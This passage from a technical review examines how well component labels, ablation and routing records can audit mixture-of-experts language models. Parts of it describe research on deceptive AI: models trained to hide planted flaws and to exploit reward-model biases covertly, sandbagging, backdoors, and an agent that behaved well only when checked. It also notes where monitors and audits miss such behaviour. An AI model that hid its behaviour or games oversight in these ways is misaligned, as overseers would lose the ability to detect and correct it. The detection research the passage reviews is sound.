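The form of the router may matter less than these training choices. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compares a standard router with one that scores experts only by the angle between the hidden state and each expert's row. Trained the same way, the two produced experts with similarly coherent vocabularies. In the angle-based models, 44 to 54 percent of the specialization was still syntactic. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training procedure drives specialization, but their comparison mainly shows that changing the router in this way had little effect.

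The balancing experiments and EMO provide much stronger evidence that training choices affect what experts specialize in, because researchers changed the training objective and kept the architecture the same. Whether experts divide text by topic therefore depends partly on training, and we can't assume Mixtral's weak topical pattern is typical of MoE models. Before applying findings from one model to another, an auditor should find out how much text the developers balanced over and whether they restricted routing by document or domain. The auditor can't infer either from the number of experts or the size of the full training batch.

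## What can be learned by labelling each component

In the most direct kind of component audit, the auditor labels each component and infers from the labels what the model can or will do. A few good experiments on one component can support the claim that it does X. But the claim that nothing in the model does Y covers all the components at once, including any uses that the labels leave out. Safety questions often involve this second kind of claim. For example, a company might want to know that a model will never write weaker code for one particular customer.

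The expert labels in *SAE Interprets MoE* show that it is much harder to establish that a layer does nothing with a topic than that an expert contributes to it. The labels are good evidence that Expert 50 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B contributes to features for Java. But art appears in only one of that layer's 128 labels, alongside animals. GPT-5.5 had instructions to drop lighter themes from crowded labels, so art could easily have disappeared from the list. An auditor who then concluded that the layer did nothing with art would have been wrong.

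Redundancy makes labeling more likely to reveal a behavior, although it makes ablation less informative. Suppose five experts can each carry out some behavior, and each expert's label independently has a 50 percent chance of including it. An auditor who reads all five labels has a 97 percent chance of finding the behavior, compared with 50 percent if only one expert can carry it out.

### How many labels an audit needs

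The number of labels depends heavily on which unit is labelled. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, and each expert has 768 neurons. The dictionaries in *SAE Interprets MoE* cover only three layers, so the last row below assumes that every layer has a dictionary of the same size. The reading times assume one minute per label and 2,000 working hours per year.

| Unit | Per layer | All 48 layers | Time to read every label |
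|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 128 | 6,144 | 102 hours |
| Neurons in experts | 98,304 | 4.7 million | 39 years |
| Latents | 1.05 million | 50 million | 419 years |

One person could read every expert label in less than three weeks. A complete audit would also need labels for the attention heads, which are not in the table.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are a sensible unit to label. In their account, most neurons in an expert each respond to a single concept, and the router sends the expert a related family of tokens, so the neurons together should perform one describable task. A dense feed-forward block, by contrast, runs on every token and may do thousands of unrelated things. Labeling experts also avoids training a sparse autoencoder for every layer. The step from neurons to experts is weak, however, because an expert's 768 neurons could each respond to a different concept.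 Lasy and colleagues found that the features that best predict an expert's selection fall into about 11 clusters, so an auditor with only 6,144 labels would have to fit many uses into each label.

Language models can write and read labels much faster than people, so labelling neurons is more realistic than the table suggests. Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and proposes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons at large scale. Tigges and colleagues tested how much information such labels carry in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A model used only a neuron's label to simulate its strong activations token by token. These simulations reversed part of the damage from ablating the neuron, amounting to 73 percent of the most that the method could have reversed.

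Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the experts raised the average loss by only 2.9 percent. If the same were true of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an auditor could ignore all but about 23,000 of the roughly 295,000 expert neurons that run on each token, but might miss rare behavior that barely affects average loss. For example, if the weak activations were essential on one token in a million, and removing them raised the loss there by 10, the average would rise by only 0.00001.

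More labels also mean more false leads. If 1 percent of labels wrongly suggested a dangerous behavior, an auditor would have to investigate about 61 experts or 47,000 neurons. An auditor faces the same problem when looking at what is active in a single conversation. A 500-token answer from a 48-layer model would produce 2.4 million activations if 100 latents were active per token in each layer. Der, Kamath and Thompson describe this problem in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* and add that many features concern syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety.

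To remedy this, they averaged the hidden states over a whole turn of conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A language model preferred the resulting features as a complete description of the turn 77 percent of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74 percent of the time using these features, compared with 95 percent using features for individual tokens. The shorter list of features lost some of the details that made the turn recognizable.

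### Rare uses and strong examples

An auditor cannot label a use that never appears in the text. If a behavior occurs with probability $p$ at each token, independently of other tokens, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ tokens is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

The table applies this to the amounts of text in several of the studies.

| Text examined | Behavior once per million tokens | Behavior once per billion tokens |
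|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens (Herbst and colleagues) | 86% | 0.2% |
| 10 million tokens (Lasy and colleagues, source test) | Over 99.9% | 1% |
| 1.5 billion tokens (*SAE Interprets MoE*) | Nearly 100% | 78% |
| 10 billion tokens (Tigges and colleagues) | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% |

Even a behavior that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about ten times a day in a service that processed 10 billion tokens a day. Real behaviors tend to cluster in particular documents, which makes them easier to miss than one would expect from these percentages.

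The model that writes the label has to read an example of the behavior, so the text collection merely containing one is not enough. In Herbst and colleagues' method, the model reads 20 excerpts of 32 tokens for each expert, a total of 640 tokens. If a behavior occurs once per million tokens and the expert responds no more strongly during it than at other times, the chance that any of the excerpts contains it is only about 0.06 percent. Searching a larger collection would not help, because the model would still read only 20 excerpts. The method would probably find the behavior if some of the expert's strongest contributions occurred during it, so rare behaviors are most likely to be missed when the expert's contributions to them are also weak.

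Reading ordinary examples instead of the strongest ones would partly fix this. An auditor needs about 3 million tokens of text to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one instance of a once-per-million behavior. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives one token in 16, so if the behavior always used that expert, a random sample of about 190,000 of the expert's own tokens would be enough. Sampling all 6,144 experts this way would take about 1.2 billion tokens, plus the surrounding context. A language model could read that much text at some expense. For a once-per-billion behavior, the total would be over a trillion tokens.

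Ordinary text will not reveal a behavior that depends on a secret phrase, however much of it auditors examine. They can look for such behavior by writing new inputs, and Tigges and colleagues show that labels can guide this search. A language model used descriptions of neurons to write passages that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful beyond the text that produced them. It also means that even this large collection lacked the inputs that activate those neurons most strongly. But the search starts from a neuron's known use, so auditors have no reason to look for a secret trigger that the description omits.

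### When experts act together

A complete set of expert labels would still leave out what experts do in combination. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight of 128 experts for each token in each layer, and the number of possible groups is

$$\binom{128}{8} \approx 1.43 \times 10^{12}$$

That is about 1.4 trillion groups per layer, but only 128 labels. The groups matter because the effects of experts do not simply add up. Later layers are nonlinear, so two experts can together trigger something that neither triggers alone. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two experts and each is either 0 or 1. The neuron is active only when both experts contribute, which accurate labels for each expert would not reveal.

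Only a small share of the possible groups occurs in any sample, because each token uses one group per layer. The 1.5 billion tokens in *SAE Interprets MoE* can include at most 0.1 percent of them. That could still be as many as 1.5 billion groups, far too many to label individually, though the study does not report how many different ones occurred.

Most groups of experts may not need labels of their own, because their effects come mainly from one or two members. *SAE Interprets MoE* provides some evidence. In layer 30, the largest of the eight contributions to a latent averaged about half of the total, the next two averaged 18.5 and 11.5 percent, and the smallest averaged only 0.5 percent. If interactions mostly involved pairs, there would be far fewer groups to check. The model has about 18.9 million pairs of experts, including pairs within and across layers.

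This evidence has limits. About 100 latents are active at each token, and different experts may contribute most to each one, so all eight experts can matter at once even if one or two account for most of any single latent. In layer 30, 13.6 percent of latents (about 143,000) had no dominant expert, so no expert's label would show where they came from. The method also ignores negative contributions, so an expert that mainly suppressed a feature would get no label for doing so. Most importantly, the percentages describe how experts jointly produce a layer's output, not how later layers respond to it, so they cannot show that interactions between experts are rare.

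### Labels that change with the text

The choice of text affects common uses as well as rare ones. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that explanations of neurons in BERT changed with the dataset. Shone and Dunlap list this as one reason researchers moved away from neurons. In the MoE results described earlier, the most used experts and the most important neurons also changed considerably between multiple-choice questions and other text.

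A component's label also depends on the kind of evidence used to make it. *SAE Interprets MoE* made three word clouds for Expert 72. The first used the tokens that the router sent to the expert, and mostly contained words such as "the", "and" and "of". The second left out the five most common words and gave more weight to distinctive ones. It was more informative, but still barely showed the expert's work on algorithms. That work became clear only in the third cloud, which used descriptions of the latents that the expert dominated. One of these latents was active only on the "<=" sign in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. A count of tokens would have recorded the sign but not the context in which it appeared.

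The automated description of the "John" neuron has the opposite problem, because it covers when the neuron is active but omits "John", the word the neuron adds. A search of the descriptions for "John" would miss this neuron, even though its output vector would identify it.

testingthewaters proposes testing neuron labels on less ordinary text, including random words, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model), and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post contains no experiment, but it identifies a real gap in the evidence. Tigges and colleagues' detection test, with its easy comparison against random text, does not show how well a label holds up on an attack.

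A plausible label is also weak evidence unless the labeling method has a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because the standard analysis did not correct for its many comparisons. A component audit makes thousands or millions of comparisons. Running the same labeling method on an untrained copy of the model would show how many convincing labels to expect by chance.

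### Audits with a planted flaw

Researchers can test auditing tools by training a flaw into a model and asking investigators to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test covered here, *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model. They also trained the models not to admit the behavior when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

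With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. This tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, so it did not examine the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

This experiment tested only a partial audit of the model's components. The sparse autoencoder tool used the model's activations at one layer on 50 general prompts, and showed the agent the strongest latents. Those prompts might not have activated any latent relevant to a behavior that appears only in a particular situation. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, because the agent used them too little, could not separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Better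 labels would address only some of these problems.

Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models. The researchers planted the behavior in half of the models with documents describing it, and in the other half with example conversations. For models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, success averaged 46.9 percent with the five internal tools and 40.2 percent without them. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations.

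In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed audit of one flawed model. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The developers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the auditing agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented flaws in reward models.

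Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of this test. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea that connected them. The auditor could therefore correctly label several parts of the behavior and still miss the reason for it.

The text used to train the autoencoder may explain much of this failure. In earlier work that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the planted documents, but failed with one trained without them. In this test, they deliberately used only general text. An auditor of a real model would often have to do the same, because nobody would know which documents to include.

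A natural language autoencoder did help. It is a pair of language models in which one describes an activation vector in words and the other reconstructs the vector from that description. Agents using it could identify the root cause without access to the model's training data. However, the tool describes the whole hidden state at one token and does not show what each component contributes. Its descriptions also often contain false details and take a lot of compute to produce. Running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

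Individual neurons have given more encouraging results. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with planted flaws such as backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only after a trigger, and report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. The comparison makes the search much easier because the auditor can concentrate on neurons that changed, but it would not reveal a flaw already in the original model.

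Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low test score would therefore have been poor evidence that no part of a model held the knowledge, and looking at neurons helped to show why.

An ability can also stay hidden because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which investigators tried to detect it. The investigators did not use sparse autoencoders during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. In later experiments, the researchers found features that could be weak evidence of deliberate errors, but they already knew which models were sandbagging. They still disagreed about whether the features would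 have helped the investigators.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to naturally occurring flaws. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method used to plant a flaw strongly affects how easily researchers can detect it from the model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success with flaws planted by narrow fine-tuning may not carry over to behavior that arises in ordinary training.

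These exercises mainly test whether an investigator can find something that is there. In AuditBench, every model had a planted behavior and the agent had to submit guesses, so it could never correctly report that a model had none. Testing a claim that nothing in a model produces a certain behavior would require models with and without that behavior, and a count of how often investigators wrongly reported that it was absent.

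### Full explanation as a research goal

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how those components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus toward safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses tools for this translation in monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

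Difficulty was only part of the reason. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehavior by reading what they write. Investigators also need to explain particular incidents of misbehavior. They start with a known action and can focus on what was active at the time, so they do not need a label for every component. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

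Cammarata's optimism about neurons is compatible with this change of priorities. A team that understands most of a model's neurons can do much useful research, but it cannot rule out a behavior that might depend on the rest.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is pursuing a method that could support claims about what a model almost never does, which a list of labels cannot. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure that a model acquires during training and use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if no example of the failure has appeared in a sample. If it worked, an auditor would get a probability for a specified range of inputs. Winer calls this a hoped-for pipeline, and it depends on estimation methods that ARC is still developing.

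## What can be learned by switching components off or watching which ones run

An auditor can also study components without labeling them, by switching some off or recording which ones run. Switching a component off, called ablation, shows how the rest of the model performs without it. Someone who wants to remove an ability needs this information, but it can be a poor guide to what the component did in the intact model.

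### Direct and total effects

Before the softmax, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Each component's output directly raises or lowers the logits, and the size of this change is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is how much a logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let all later layers recompute their outputs. If the later layers' outputs stayed the same, the two effects would be equal.

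McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the total and direct effects of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later computations. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Removing a layer that had directly raised the logit by 2 would therefore lower it by only about 0.6. Researchers call this self-repair.

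Two mechanisms can produce that result. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. A backup component may have started to add 0.7, in which case the model has another way to do the job. Alternatively, a later component may have been subtracting 0.7 in response to the first one, and may have stopped. In this second mechanism, called erasure, nothing has taken over, and the model was getting a benefit of only 0.3 from the component before it was removed. McGrath and colleagues found signs of both. Other attention layers accounted for more of the response to early ablations, and reduced erasure by feed-forward blocks accounted for nearly all of it by layer 23 of 32.

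### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. In several models, later components partly made up for the removal of many heads in the later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

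Some of this repair is a side effect of normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the hidden state by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the hidden state, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges every other component's contribution:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

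Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other component changes its output. On average, normalization offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough. They advise against setting outputs to zero, which changes the length most.

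They also found that a few neurons often do much of the remaining repair, but not always the same ones. For one head in Pythia-160M, they identified the ten neurons that repaired most on each token, and no neuron was among the ten on more than 16 percent of tokens. An auditor therefore can't expect to find one fixed set of neurons that compensates for the loss of a given head.

### Backups and steady opposition

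The best-known example of backups comes from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the gap between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from 2.57. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads in this model. Removing them together with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

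Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore removes a known set of heads $\mathcal{S}$ first. For each remaining head $u$, it then measures how much more the output depends on $u$ than before:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S}\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

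Here $z$ is the list of logits after removing the heads in the subscript, $z_0$ is the original list, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, against 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on starting with the right heads. Even in this small model, an auditor who did not know which heads to start with would have 487,344 groups of three to try.

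Erasure occurs in the same circuit. Two heads normally lower the scores of names already in the text, and they lower them less once the copying heads are switched off. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair to these two heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers changed their signal gradually. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is halfway between its values for a true statement and for the matching false one, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite kind of statement. They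 then measured how much each later component $r$ supported the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

In 68 of 81 components, the response followed a reliable slope, and for 52 of them the slope was negative. A backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would instead produce a flat line with a sudden rise. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, for example, the component lowers support for the correct verdict by 1 in the normal model and raises it by 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 0. An investigator who saw only those two points might conclude that the component had switched on as a backup, when its response had changed steadily between them.

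The same experiment shows why setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. If a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, setting it to 2 removes the distinction, but setting it to 0 pushes it past its value for false statements, even when the statement is true.

Gong and colleagues treat the backup heads in GPT-2 as dormant, but Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test were already working against the copying heads. The evidence for steady opposition is good for the true/false task, because lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two others. But one task with one-word answers can't establish that all self-repair works this way. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads also copy names on more general text, so "backup" may describe their role in the test sentences better than their role in general. On either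 account, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component does not matter.

Self-repair is not universal, however. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the animacy circuits it had found in four models, then repeated the search on what remained. It found no compact backup in any of the models, although the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

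### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Ablation and related methods can suggest where a model stores a fact. It seems natural to change the fact by editing the weights there, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the location hardly helps. They located facts by causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt about a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and record the probability of the right answer. For "Seattle" it was 0.923.
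2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject, which lowered the probability to 0.001.
3. Copy the original outputs of a few neighboring feed-forward blocks into the noisy run, and see how much of the probability returns.

Tracing treats layers as carrying a fact if copying in their outputs from an uncorrupted run restores most of the probability of the correct answer. One study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then edited the model at various layers to make it give a false answer. At the layer that editing methods normally use, stronger tracing results went with slightly less successful edits (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

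Those two percentages make the case look a little stronger than it is. Edits were over 96 percent successful on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Results for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, are more persuasive. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

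Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information carried by other layers. If so, a successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored at the edited layer. They studied short factual prompts in two fairly small models, so the relationship between storage and editing could differ for other kinds of knowledge. Even so, an auditor should test where a model holds a fact separately from where a developer can change it.

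### Choosing the location before training

Removing a whole subject from a trained model is similarly difficult. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cite earlier evidence that models can quickly relearn a concept after pruning, possibly because it is hard to find exactly the right components in a trained model. They instead choose the components first and train the model so that it learns the subject in those components.

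The version in Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is the simplest to write down. For a training text $z$, each parameter $\theta_j$ gets the update

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the text is about the subject to be removed, $m_j$ is 1 for the designated parameters and 0 for all others, so only the designated ones learn from it. On text known to be about something else, the designated parameters are off, so the others learn to work without them. Text with no clear label updates everything. After training, developers set the designated parameters to zero.

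An alternative is to leave texts on the subject out of the training data, which requires accurate labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98 percent of its targets, but more than half of the text it removes is harmless. Steering what the model learns about the subject into designated parameters tolerates labeling errors better. Once those parameters can predict text on the subject, they also help predict texts that the labels missed, which leaves less error for the other parameters to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

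They tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by steering only 20 kinds of token, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair the damage, then retrained it on two virology documents. The table shows the increase in loss compared with the original model.

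| Stage | Virology text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Right after deletion | 1.687 | 1.939 |
| After repair and retraining | 0.182 | 0.032 |

Deletion alone hurt the model's predictions on ordinary text more than on virology text. The damage became specific to virology only after the repair, when the typical probability of the correct token was about 17 percent lower on virology text and 3 percent lower on ordinary text. The model retained much of its knowledge of virology.

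In a more demanding test, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model's loss on biology back to its usual level.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
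| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Steering biology into designated parameters | 92 million tokens |

Steering was therefore about seven times as resistant to retraining as RMU, and as resistant as the strictest filter. For the same loss of biology knowledge, it also kept more knowledge of neighboring subjects than filtering did. But training with steering needed 6 percent more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects. In a test on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues found that filtering resisted retraining best when every relevant story was labeled, while steering did better when some labels were missing.

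Confining labeled text on a subject to its own expert is not enough to keep the subject there. In the same test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with one expert per layer for stories about forests and trees and another for everything else. Removing the forest expert worked only when all the forest stories had labels. When some did not, the general expert learned about forests from them, and the model predicted forest stories better without the forest expert than with it. Absorption could not occur because only one of the two experts ran on each text.

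*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to existing MoE models. The method freezes the attention layers and other shared parts, then trains the model on hazardous and general text. Of the experts, hazardous text can update only a chosen set, and the router cannot send general text to that set. Both kinds of text update the router. The original experts may already contain hazardous knowledge. No step deletes it directly, so the method relies on it fading as those experts train on general text.

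Steering can also separate behaviors. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid, but they could check which one it had reached in only some rounds. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost when someone was checking and to seek it otherwise. With steering, the two behaviors developed in separate experts, and the diamond expert on its own performed well even in unchecked rounds. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the approach to much larger models, using language models with 8 billion parameters for learning from rewards and 32 billion for learning from examples. It steers the unintended behavior into small modules added to a frozen model, and its monitors have systematic blind spots, as a real overseer might.

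EMO provides weaker evidence about removal than these experiments do. Keeping a quarter of its experts preserved most of its performance on a subject, so those experts are nearly sufficient for that subject. Showing that they are also necessary would require removing them and testing the model with the remaining experts. EMO's developers, Ryan Wang and colleagues, suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in children's products, but whether this would work depends on the result of that second test. Functions held in few components are generally easier to inspect and to damage.

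### Routing records as a monitor

Ryan Wang and colleagues propose using records of which experts ran to catch mismatches. If a model answers a mathematics question while relying heavily on experts for creative writing or low-quality web text, someone should take a closer look. They don't report a test of this proposal, but a monitor based on it could work as follows:

1. Run the model on trusted examples from each subject, and record how often each expert runs.
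2. Identify the subject of a new conversation from its text.
3. Compare the conversation's expert use with the record for that subject, and flag it if the two differ too much.

Expert choices probably reveal a lot about the text a model is processing. Xi Wang and colleagues point to security research that treats them as a channel through which users' queries can leak, including a 2026 paper by Nuriyev and Kulp whose title says that expert selections reveal "(almost) as much as text". A company that kept routing records would therefore have to protect them as carefully as the conversations. The records are compact, though. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs six of 64 experts per token in each MoE layer, so a layer's choices for each token fit in 36 bits, while the hidden state that determines them has 2,048 numbers.

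But the auditor usually has the text already, so the records are useful only if they show something the text does not. The study closest to testing this, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026), found that differences in how often experts ran only modestly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Mixtral's experts hardly divide text by topic, so a model like EMO might do better. The study also tested for harmful requests, which are different from mismatches between a text's subject and the experts that run on it.

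The monitor would also have to cover the answer, because the prompt's routing may not predict the answer's routing. Even then, a mismatch could have a harmless cause, such as an unusual writing style. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 has a mismatch that matters, and the monitor catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the others. Then fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would have a mismatch that matters.

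The router's confidence might also help to detect unfamiliar input. When Xi Wang and colleagues reversed or shuffled the tokens in 16 passages, the highest probability that the router gave any expert fell on average. However, scrambled text is easy to recognize without this signal.

Monitoring is easier to interpret when developers have chosen what a component should hold. Cloud and colleagues suggest watching for strong activity in the parameters where developers tried to place knowledge of a subject, and restricting access when it appears. Such activity would be a meaningful warning, but its absence would be less informative because some of the knowledge could have leaked into other parameters during training.

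### Matching evidence to audit questions

The last column assumes that the auditor uses new text and a suitable comparison, such as equally active components.

| Audit question | Component evidence | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this component help with a task? | Ablation harms the task much more than other tasks | Well, for the kinds of input tested |
| Is this component irrelevant to a task? | Ablation has little effect | Poorly, since other components may compensate |
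| What could take over from these components? | Other components matter more once these are gone | Fairly well for a known circuit; a spread-out replacement could escape notice |
| Where should a developer edit a fact? | Causal tracing | Poorly; test the edits themselves |
| Has a subject been removed? | Loss after deletion and retraining | Moderately; depends on how much retraining the auditor tries |
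| Does any component produce a rare behavior? | Labels for all components | Well if a label reveals it and a test confirms it; poorly if none does |
| Is the model using unexpected experts? | Routing records for the prompt and the answer | Well for which experts ran; uncertain for why |
| Do old labels still apply after an update? | Neuron rankings before and after | Moderately for most labels; poorly for changes in a few neurons |
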